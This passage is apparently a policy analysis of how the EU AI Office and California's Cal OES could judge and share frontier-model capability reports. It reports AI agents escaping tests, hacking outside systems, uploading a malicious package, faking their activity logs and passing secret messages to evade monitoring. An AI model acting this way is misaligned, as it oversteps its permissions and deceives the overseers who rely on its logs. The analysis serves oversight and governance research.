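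Article 78's protection of trade secrets does not apply in certain cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, including disclosure to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. Officials could argue that preventing an attack on another country is such an interest.

There is clearly demand for more sharing. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a Future Society report that calls existing mechanisms for sharing cross-border AI risks "inadequate". This demand does not prove that the withheld details would have helped, but some institutions have shown that they can describe AI incidents openly. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents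 acting without permission against real systems and people during tests, as Schwab and colleagues recount. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. If it can publish that much, a confidential message to another government can presumably contain at least as much.

### One capability report, field by field

Suppose a developer reports that a model used only by its own staff can take over a controller that runs water pumps in a dozen countries. Such a report would contain the kind of information an assessing agency needs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal that a standard incident report include the type of incident, the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the context. A capability report gives the test results and the release plan instead of the harm and who was affected.

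A group of experts whose work shaped SB 53 suggested that general details about a model's risks can be public, while specific details of a vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it. The table sorts the fields this way.

| Field | Content of the invented report | What the sender does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Company name and internal code name | Withholds it and forwards any questions |
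| Ability | Takes over the controller through a network, without human help | Sends it |
| Product at risk | Maker, model number and software versions | Sends it in confidence |
| Test results | 14 successes in 20 attempts; an outside tester got similar results | Sends them |
| Method | The flaw, the commands and the model's tools | Withholds it from other states, but makes sure the manufacturer has it |
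| Training | Data and techniques that produced the ability | Withholds it as a trade secret |
| Security | Where the model runs, who can use it and known weak points | Withholds it, since it would help a thief |
| Release plan | Public launch in eight weeks | Sends only an estimate of when outsiders may have the ability |

After the assessing agency has added its own judgement and advice, the outward notification might read:

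> TLP:AMBER. An AI model can take over the pump controller named below, over a network and without human help. It succeeded in 14 of 20 tests, and an outside tester got similar results. The model is not public, but outsiders may have a similar ability within two months. The manufacturer is preparing a fix. Until it is ready, disconnect these controllers from the internet. Our duty desk takes questions at any hour.

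A water company can act on this without knowing how the attack works, because it can still find out whether it owns the controller, disconnect it and install the fix. The recipient's specialists, however, cannot repeat the test or program their monitoring systems to recognise the attack. If disconnecting the pumps is expensive, the government has to decide how far it trusts the sender. The outside tester's result helps it decide, and so would marking each statement as "known" or "potential", a practice that Sidhu and colleagues describe in one system for classifying AI failures.

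The product's name is the most important field in the notification, but it is also the one a cautious lawyer would be most likely to remove, because it shows attackers where to look. Without it, the notification would warn only that AI can attack industrial equipment, which water companies have already heard.

It is unclear whether Cal OES could send any of this, even to the federal government, because it came from a capability report. The AI Office would be in a better position because the developer could hardly claim a flaw in another company's product as its own trade secret, and the estimate of two months does not reveal the launch date. The AI Office would need a paragraph 5 arrangement only if the recipient asked for the withheld technical fields.

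Redaction works much less well if the model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. There is no controller to disconnect and no manufacturer to prepare a fix. The recipient could ask DNA synthesis companies to screen certain orders more carefully, but the companies would need to know which pathogen or sequences to look for. That is the information an export-control officer or a security agency would most want to withhold. Without it, the recipient would know there was a danger but not how to respond. For such dangers, the sender needs a confidentiality or security agreement with the recipient before the report arrives.

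For the pump controller, the receiving agency could save time by asking the developer to submit a version for foreign governments along with the full report. A developer can waive protection for its own secrets, so officials would not have to argue over each one, although a security agency could still object. The assessing agency would have to compare the two versions, since a developer close to a product launch has a reason to understate the danger.

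## What judging a capability report requires, and whether the EU AI Office can do it

To catch a danger that a developer's report understates, an agency has to understand the tests, have access to the model or to someone trustworthy who has tested it, keep dangerous details secret, compare the result with other models, and finish within days. The EU AI Office has the staff to do some of this and, since August 2026, the legal power to demand much of what it lacks. It hasn't yet shown that it can work quickly, and its powers are weakest over models that developers keep in-house.

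### What the assessor has to ask

In the invented report, a model took over a pump controller in 14 of 20 tests. An assessor should first ask what happened in the other six. The model may have lacked the skill, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool or refused the task. If the developer stopped every attempt after an hour, an attacker who let the model run longer might succeed far more often.

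The number of tests matters too. If the attempts were independent, 14 successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate from just under half to about 85%. A report of complete failure is even easier to misread. A model that succeeds in one attempt in 20 on average has a 36% chance of failing all 20 tests, but an attacker who could make a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

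Developers also make choices that a table of results does not show. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice already have to explain why they accept a model's risks, which should reveal some of these choices. An assessor still has to know the field well enough to notice a test that the developer left out.

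The agency next needs to establish whether it, or a tester it trusts, can run the same version of the model with the same tools, since a public version may refuse tasks that the internal one would perform. If the agency can't get the model, an outside tester's result is the best substitute. The agency then needs to know who paid the tester, how much access the tester had, and whether the developer could edit the findings.

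The agency also needs isolated computers, vetted staff and a record of who opened each file, because the full report describes the flaw in the controller and includes the commands that exploit it. If an engineer reads it on an ordinary office laptop and a hacker gets into the laptop, the agency has leaked a method for attacking water systems in a dozen countries.

The urgency of a warning depends most on whether a model already on the market can do what the report describes. If one can, attackers may already have the ability, and water companies should disconnect their pumps today. If only the developer's unreleased model can, the companies have some time. To tell which is true, the agency must already have tested rival models on similar tasks, and recently, because models improve quickly. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS,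 notes that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of security tasks from Stanford University, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years.

Finally, the assessor has to work out what the agency can say by the end of the week, and how confidently. An AI agency could hardly set up an unfamiliar model and repeat 20 tests within the 48 hours that health officials have to assess an urgent outbreak report. But it could read the records of the successful runs and question the outside tester. It could also ask the controller's manufacturer whether the flaw is real, which the manufacturer can check without the model. No similar check exists for a report that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can safely make the pathogen to confirm it.

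### A trial of eight criteria on ten incidents

Once an agency knows how serious a danger is, it needs criteria for deciding whether other countries should hear of it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out a set of criteria on real incidents. Their paper is a companion to the proposal for common escalation criteria that Gomez and Ball published the same year. The criteria form a flow chart, rather like Annex 2 of the health rules:

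1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
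6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The researchers applied the questions to each incident, noted what evidence was available at different times, and then changed some of the facts to see whether the result would differ.

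| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code; sexual deepfakes from Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; a Russian-linked network that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
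| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; AI targeting by the Israeli military; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI played a clear part, such as the espionage case. They can fail when data is missing. The researchers discarded the ricin case at the start because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If a developer's logs had shown that its model helped with the poison, the case would have gone straight to "escalate" under the third criterion. Gomez and colleagues call the general problem "detection asymmetry". Developers can see a dangerous request but not the harm that follows, while the authorities see only the harm. Developers also have the least incentive to report. More data from them would not always help. No AI company's records would have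 revealed the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered.

Missing definitions caused different failures. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Each image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, so the incident looks serious only if assessors count the images together. Even then, the severity scale has no good description of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Passing the severity test requires a 4. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories, and the method has no way to combine those scores, but the paper records both as passing once the researchers grouped the individual cases. At least two of the five escalations therefore seem to depend on the researchers' judgement rather than the scale.

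Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These users live all over the world, so they would meet a criterion for cross-border spread every day. The paper suggests copying the approach of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. But regulators would first need common definitions and continuous data from several developers.

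The paper also criticizes California's SB 53 for waiting until harm has occurred, which is true of every kind of critical safety incident except a model's deception of its own developer. However, the paper cites section 1107 of the Labor Code, which is in a chapter that protects whistleblowers. The duty to report incidents to the state uses a separate definition in the Business and Professions Code, under which theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The property damage that the paper mentions is not enough on its own.

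In another respect, SB 53's reporting rule is wider than the paper suggests. The paper gives the law's thresholds as more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, but those figures apply only to harm from a catastrophic risk. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured as a result, the developer must report it. The paper also leaves out capability reports, which SB 53 requires even if nobody has been hurt, so the criticism is fair of California's incident reports but not of the whole law.

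Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who chose them also designed the criteria. None of the ten was a capability report. Even the third criterion, which doesn't require harm, applies only when a developer sees its model do something dangerous in real use, not in a laboratory test. The pump-controller report would have no obvious place in the flow chart, because nothing has happened yet.

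The paper offers a starting point for such cases. It justifies acting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, if severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and if no single actor can see both the danger and its consequences. The pump report meets the first condition, because the launch is eight weeks away, and the third, because the developer doesn't know who owns the controllers. Only a technical assessor can judge whether it meets the second, because that depends on how good the developer's tests were.

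### The AI Office's staff

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official put the AI Office's staff at 145 at the end of July 2026, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Earlier that year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an answer to the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds, particularly cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave the number as "more than 125" in May.

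The code's drafters expected the strictest duties to fall on 5 to 15 companies, so the safety unit has roughly two to eight people per company. That is probably enough to read every report closely, but not many if two developers report urgent dangers in the same week, because the Office also has to write guidance, develop testing methods and investigate breaches.

The Office was slow to hire people who could judge capability reports. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office was under pressure to balance nationalities. It then had just over 125 people and planned to hire 35 more by the end of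 2025, but seven months after that deadline it had added only about 20.

The AI Office still attracted some strong specialists, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute, who were among its early recruits. Senior posts took longer to fill. The safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse took over in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy.

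The post of lead scientific adviser matters more for judging capability reports, because the adviser is supposed to focus on testing and evaluating models. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission took about 20 months to announce an appointment. The adviser is now Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has now filled both senior vacancies, but neither appointee has had long to build a team that can handle an emergency.

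Critics think the team is too small. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, but they had 72 in July. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 positions should become available during 2027. Even if the Commission fills them all, the two units would have just over half the staff Voss wanted.

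### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Office can also consult experts it could not hire. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They come from inside and outside the EU, including Canada, China and the United States, so the citizenship rule doesn't limit the panel. Their specialities include capability evaluation, offensive hacking and the security of developers' own systems. All have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

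The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90 of the AI Act. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a reasoned alert. The Office may then investigate, so an alert could start an assessment even if the developer had reported nothing. The panel can also ask the Commission to require a developer to provide information the panel needs.

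But an alert goes to the AI Office, and Article 90 does not provide for passing it to anyone outside the EU. The risk must also be at EU level, so if the vulnerable pump controllers were all in Indonesia, the panel would have to argue that the model threatened Europe too before it could issue an alert. That is usually easy to argue for an ability as general as hacking, but it would be harder for a danger that depended on one country's infrastructure or language.

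Panel members also have other jobs, mostly in universities, so the Office can't assume that the right expert will be free on a particular night. Some of the people best able to judge a developer's tests work with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, leads Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies. Members have published declarations of interest, but the Office would still have to check for conflicts before showing an expert a confidential report. The Commission's list of members, updated in November, includes Abate. If the list is current, he both advises the Office and belongs to the independent body that is supposed to alert it.

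On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and the use of AI to improve AI. The meeting took place more than two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. That delay is reasonable for working out what a series of incidents means, but too long for deciding whether to warn another government.

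### Powers over developers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models itself under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to a model through a programming interface or by other means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament in May that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe in extreme cases (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

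The Office began using the power to demand information within weeks. In its first requests, it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as a clear change.

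In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests about the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. Either way, the Office had read the companies' voluntary disclosures and concluded that important information was missing, which is the first thing an assessor of capability reports must be able to do.

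Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts testing that a developer does before releasing a model, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such testing. This made enforcement over the Hugging Face breach uncertain, according to a New York Times investigation (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The same doubt would affect many capability reports, because a developer can discover a dangerous ability months before it sells the model in Europe, or in a model that it never sells. If the developer refused to let the Office test that model, the Office might have to win a legal argument before it could judge the report, and another country's need for a warning would not strengthen the Office's case.

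### Five months to reach Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It limited the preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government. European officials could read Anthropic's account of the danger to their computer systems but could not test it. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Parliament also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models that month, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported.

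Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the offer on 1 June. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access yet.

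Later in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, on national security grounds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview. ENISA may have lost only the prospect of access, since it had not been using the model a few weeks earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the preview and found that it completed expert-level security tasks more than 70% of the time.

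On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The day before, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5 was one of four models that had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. The model had therefore acted on systems outside the company before any EU agency is known to have tested it.

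ENISA waited five months for access to Mythos but only about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic. In May, the Commission had promised to use its new powers to secure access if necessary. It had held those powers for more than five weeks when Regnier made his announcement, in which he credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The episode therefore shows what the EU can get by negotiating, but not how fast a formal demand under Article 92 would work.

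Techzine reports that ENISA also did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards. The Commission and Anthropic have not said exactly how they configured the model that ENISA received. If an assessor used ENISA's version to check a claim about 5.1 and the test failed, the claim might be false, or the two versions might just behave differently.

The access went to ENISA rather than to the AI Office. This makes some sense because ENISA specialises in computer security and supports the Commission department that contains the Office. But it adds a step, because ENISA's testers would have to tell the Office what they found, and it is unclear what would happen next if they found something serious. Neither body is responsible for passing the result to a government outside the EU.

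CEPS draws the harshest conclusion. It argues that the AI Act's text already mostly covers models like Mythos, and that the EU's real weakness is its dependence on developers' own statements and on their permission to examine the models. It wants an AI Office that can evaluate offensive hacking abilities itself. Commission officials accept part of this. Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general, told Parliament in May that the existing framework was "designed to be future-proof" and that the EU now needed to implement it properly. Her reply is convincing about the law but does not address the complaint about capacity. No European law could have stopped the US order, and if Washington can suspend foreign access to a model overnight, the Office needs another source of evidence, such as a tester it trusts in the developer's own country.

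### Secrets, comparisons and speed

The negotiations over Mythos at least forced the EU to prepare for secret material. A source told Agence Europe in June that the priority was a framework "guaranteeing secure access to the model" (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Since ENISA is now testing the model, such a framework presumably exists, and arranging access to the next company's model should take less time. But the framework was built for a hacking model at a cybersecurity agency. A report on pathogens would need different specialists with different clearances, and it would go to the AI Office in Brussels, not ENISA in Greece.

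The Office is better placed than most governments to compare models. It receives reports from several competing developers, so it may be the first to notice that two of them have found the same ability in their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the code that sets out what these reports contain. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Office can also download open-weight models, including the leading Chinese ones, and test them without asking anyone. But comparing reports is difficult because, as Martino Lena argues, developers use their own definitions and criteria. Two reports of a "high" hacking risk may describe quite different abilities, and the Office would have to run both models on the same tasks to find out.

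Speed is the hardest requirement for the Office to meet. It sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect, and in mid-October it was still seeking information about incidents from the summer. Those were investigations into whether companies had obeyed the law, which have to be thorough and may end in court. Judging a capability report for a warning instead requires a quick provisional answer, which the assessor can correct later. If the Office treats every report as the start of an enforcement case, it will be slow, and developers' lawyers will check each answer before it leaves the company.

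Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. A resident engineer who already knew how the company ran its tests could find out the same afternoon what happened in the six failed attempts. The engineer could also see a model before its release, when the Office's right to demand access is most doubtful. But to cover the developers that matter most, the team would have to work in the United States, where the government could restrict its access as it restricted ENISA's.

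## Whether California's Office of Emergency Services can judge such reports

Cal OES is much further than the AI Office from being able to judge developers' reports. SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or question a developer, and the Governor's budget proposed only two posts for the work. It does have long experience of taking urgent calls and passing them on, and it could visit several of the largest frontier developers without crossing a border because they have their headquarters in California.

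### Spills, earthquakes and the duty desk

Cal OES leads the state's response to major disasters. It moves firefighters and equipment between regions, secures federal aid and oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

The office's State Warning Center has staff on duty at all hours. A company that spills a significant amount of a hazardous chemical must call the centre immediately. A duty officer records what escaped, how much and where, gives the report a number, and sends it to the agencies concerned, such as the county's hazardous-materials inspectors or the regional water board. Those agencies judge how dangerous the spill is.

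Much of this would carry over to AI. The centre could take a developer's call at 3 am, ask for missing details and wake a named specialist. OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal would not have sat unread there for a day and a half. But an officer who takes a call about chlorine can pass it to people who have dealt with chlorine before. No California agency is responsible for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so an officer with a complete and accurate capability report would have nowhere obvious to send it.

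Earthquake forecasts are closer to capability reports than spill reports are, because both concern something that has not happened yet. The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of scientists, advises Cal OES on whether forecasts are credible. In September 2016 a swarm of small earthquakes began near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault, and the US Geological Survey put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within a week at between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100. Cal OES consulted the council and issued an advisory to counties in southern California. No large earthquake followed. The office therefore knows how to issue a warning that rests on other people's technical judgement and will probably turn out to be a false alarm, but it has no such council for AI.

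### What SB 53 requires the office to do

The section of the code that CounselStack reproduces gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it through Cal OES's online portal. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority need not be Cal OES. A company could call the police first and send its report to the portal two weeks later, so the Warning Center's night staff, the office's main strength, might not be involved in the most urgent cases.

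Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, and it may review those from the public. The section does not require it to review the summaries of risk assessments, which are California's capability reports. Cal OES only has to provide a way to submit them, limit who sees them and protect them from theft.

The yearly report to the Legislature, first due on 1 January 2027, also does not have to mention capability reports, so legislators may not learn from it how many arrived or whether anybody read them.

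The section also gives Cal OES no power to request more information. A developer that learns something new after filing "may" amend its report, whereas a nuclear plant operator must keep a line of communication open with the regulator if asked. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but someone must first notice that a statement is false.

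The officer who takes a call about a spill always asks where it is, but the four items that SB 53 requires in an incident report do not include a location, the people affected or the product at risk. The list appears to be a minimum, so Cal OES could add a question to its form about which countries the affected systems are in. Adding the question would take almost no effort, and without the answer nobody can tell which foreign governments to warn.

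### Money, posts and staff

Legislators passed SB 53 without an estimate of what it would cost Cal OES, because late amendments came after the analysis of the bill's costs. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 then proposed the following, which the Senate committee left open at its hearing in March:

| Purpose | Posts | Money in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES: the two SB 53 reporting mechanisms | 2 | $618,000 |
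| Cal OES: the playbook on AI-related cyber threats | 2 | $717,000 |
| Cal OES: helping cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations | 3 | $668,000 |
| Department of Justice: SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |

Cal OES would have 1,914 posts in all. The budget describes its SB 53 money as paying for ways to submit reports and does not mention assessing them. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get four times as many people as Cal OES to work on SB 53. That split makes sense if the main task is to punish developers that break the rules, but lawyers cannot determine whether a model is dangerous.

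The office has gained at least one person who knows the subject. Michael Chen contributed to the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53 while at the University of Oxford, and now works at Cal OES, according to the report's list of authors. The report's advisers included Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of the office. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the idea behind the law as "trust but verify", meaning that developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. They write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They want the state to choose carefully now how it triages incidents, because its early choices will affect how it manages AI risks for years.

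Two people could do a useful first sort of the reports without a laboratory. If the developer is willing to answer, they could find out by telephone whether the danger is continuing, whether it affects systems outside the company, and whether the people who can fix it already know. They could not find out by telephone whether a model already on the market can do the same thing, and the urgency of a warning depends heavily on that.

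Colleagues at the cybersecurity centre could help with some reports. On 10 August the Governor announced an AI cyber defence group there. The same day, an Anthropic manager told legislators that the state's security operations centre had found 40 vulnerabilities with the company's publicly released models, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Analysts who can do that could probably confirm that a pump controller has the flaw a developer describes, if Cal OES decided they needed to know about it. They could also try the same attack with a public model. Some of their tools and training come from Anthropic, which gives state governments credits and hands-on instruction, so the state would have to make sure that nobody who relied on that help judged Anthropic's reports.

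Cal OES also has an older legal duty to analyse how generative AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Public.Law, *Government Code section 11549.65*). This gives it a reason to know which water and power systems are most exposed, but its staff would not learn from that work how to recognise a badly designed test of a model.

Cal OES's portal page does not give the number of reports the office has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The committee scheduled its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* for 27 October.

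A lack of incident reports would prove little, because few incidents qualify for reporting. Capability reports, however, should be arriving regularly. The law took effect in January 2026, so a large developer that assessed its internal models and kept to the default schedule would have sent about three by December. If half a dozen companies did so, Cal OES would have fewer than twenty reports. Two officials could read them all closely, but checking the claims would be difficult.

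### The threshold and the Hugging Face breach

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of Cal OES's homeland security division, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and for three of them, the law's wording is clear enough to determine whether the breach qualifies.

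| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury | Caused no known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Fell far below 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI's agents escaped, but caused no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguably qualifies |

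An official can apply the first three without technical knowledge, and a far better staffed agency would have had to reach the same answer on each.

The fourth is harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The agents did this during a test of hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably does not apply.

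The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The statute, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the kinds of conduct that can create such a risk. Hundreds of agents had done this together, but they were trying to steal the answers to their test, and they did limited damage. Cal OES cannot settle the question from the statute alone. Somebody has to study the logs and make a technical judgement about what the same agents might have done with a more harmful goal.

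Snow answered before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the best outside evidence in late August. Earlier in the same hearing, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, had said that the company was still finalising its investigation and could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification", noting that loss of control has both technical and legal meanings. Cal OES thus reached a firmer conclusion than the company that held the records. Snow may have seen evidence in private, or he may have meant only that the known facts did not yet require a report. But an agency able to judge the fourth category would have had good reason to wait.

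The office did not address deception in its later defence either. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but a model that fakes its logs may be reportable even if it hacks no one. This category is easy to miss, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, omits it, including only the three kinds that require harm in its definition of a critical safety incident.

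The statute's wording therefore explains most of the finding, and the office's limited ability to judge reports helps explain the rest. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would have required developers to submit reports and to have outsiders audit their safety practices every year. If legislators now lower SB 53's threshold and change nothing else, Cal OES will receive more reports that it cannot check.

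### Who could do the judging

Ten specialists would cost roughly $3 million a year, a thousandth of Cal OES's budget, based on the budget proposal's figure of about $309,000 a post. Finding them would be harder. The AI Office in Brussels struggled to compete with developers' salaries, and Cal OES would be competing with the same companies in their home state. The specialists would also have only the developer's documents unless the Legislature gave them access to models. Cal OES needs a few specialists anyway, because someone has to write the questions for an outside assessor and recognise a poor answer.

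Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act established an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. California splits those jobs between Cal OES and the Attorney General. Officials who do both jobs should learn more from each report, although a developer may be less candid with an office that can penalise it. The RAISE Act does not apply until January, so New York has no record to compare with California's. Matias and Zhang doubt that New York can effectively monitor the risks from AI agents and openly available models. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. After the faked logs at OpenAI, an assessor in either state would have to treat a model's own records with suspicion.

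Federal evaluators have more experience, since a centre within NIST has tested frontier models under agreements with their developers. But Cal OES has no clear permission to send them capability reports, the ones it most needs help with. California's relations with the federal government are also poor. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and Newsom has accused Washington of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI. Federal testers could still help with particular reports, but California would be unwise to rely on them alone.

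Outside assessors are the remaining possibility, and California has begun to build a market for them. SB 813, a recent state law, creates government-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. A July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes them as "super-auditors", able to assess whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements. Criteria for approving them are due by 1 May 2027, according to Moses. Another law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and follow rules on independence, but only from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

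Unlike a newcomer, an auditor that had already tested a model could answer Cal OES's questions within hours, but it might depend on the developer for its next contract. The developer's terms can also limit what an assessor examines. In the OpenAI investigation, the company confined METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked. If Cal OES hired the assessor itself, it could choose the questions. But it would have to argue that a contractor counts as "personnel with a specific need to know" before showing the contractor a capability report, and the developer could still refuse access to the model.

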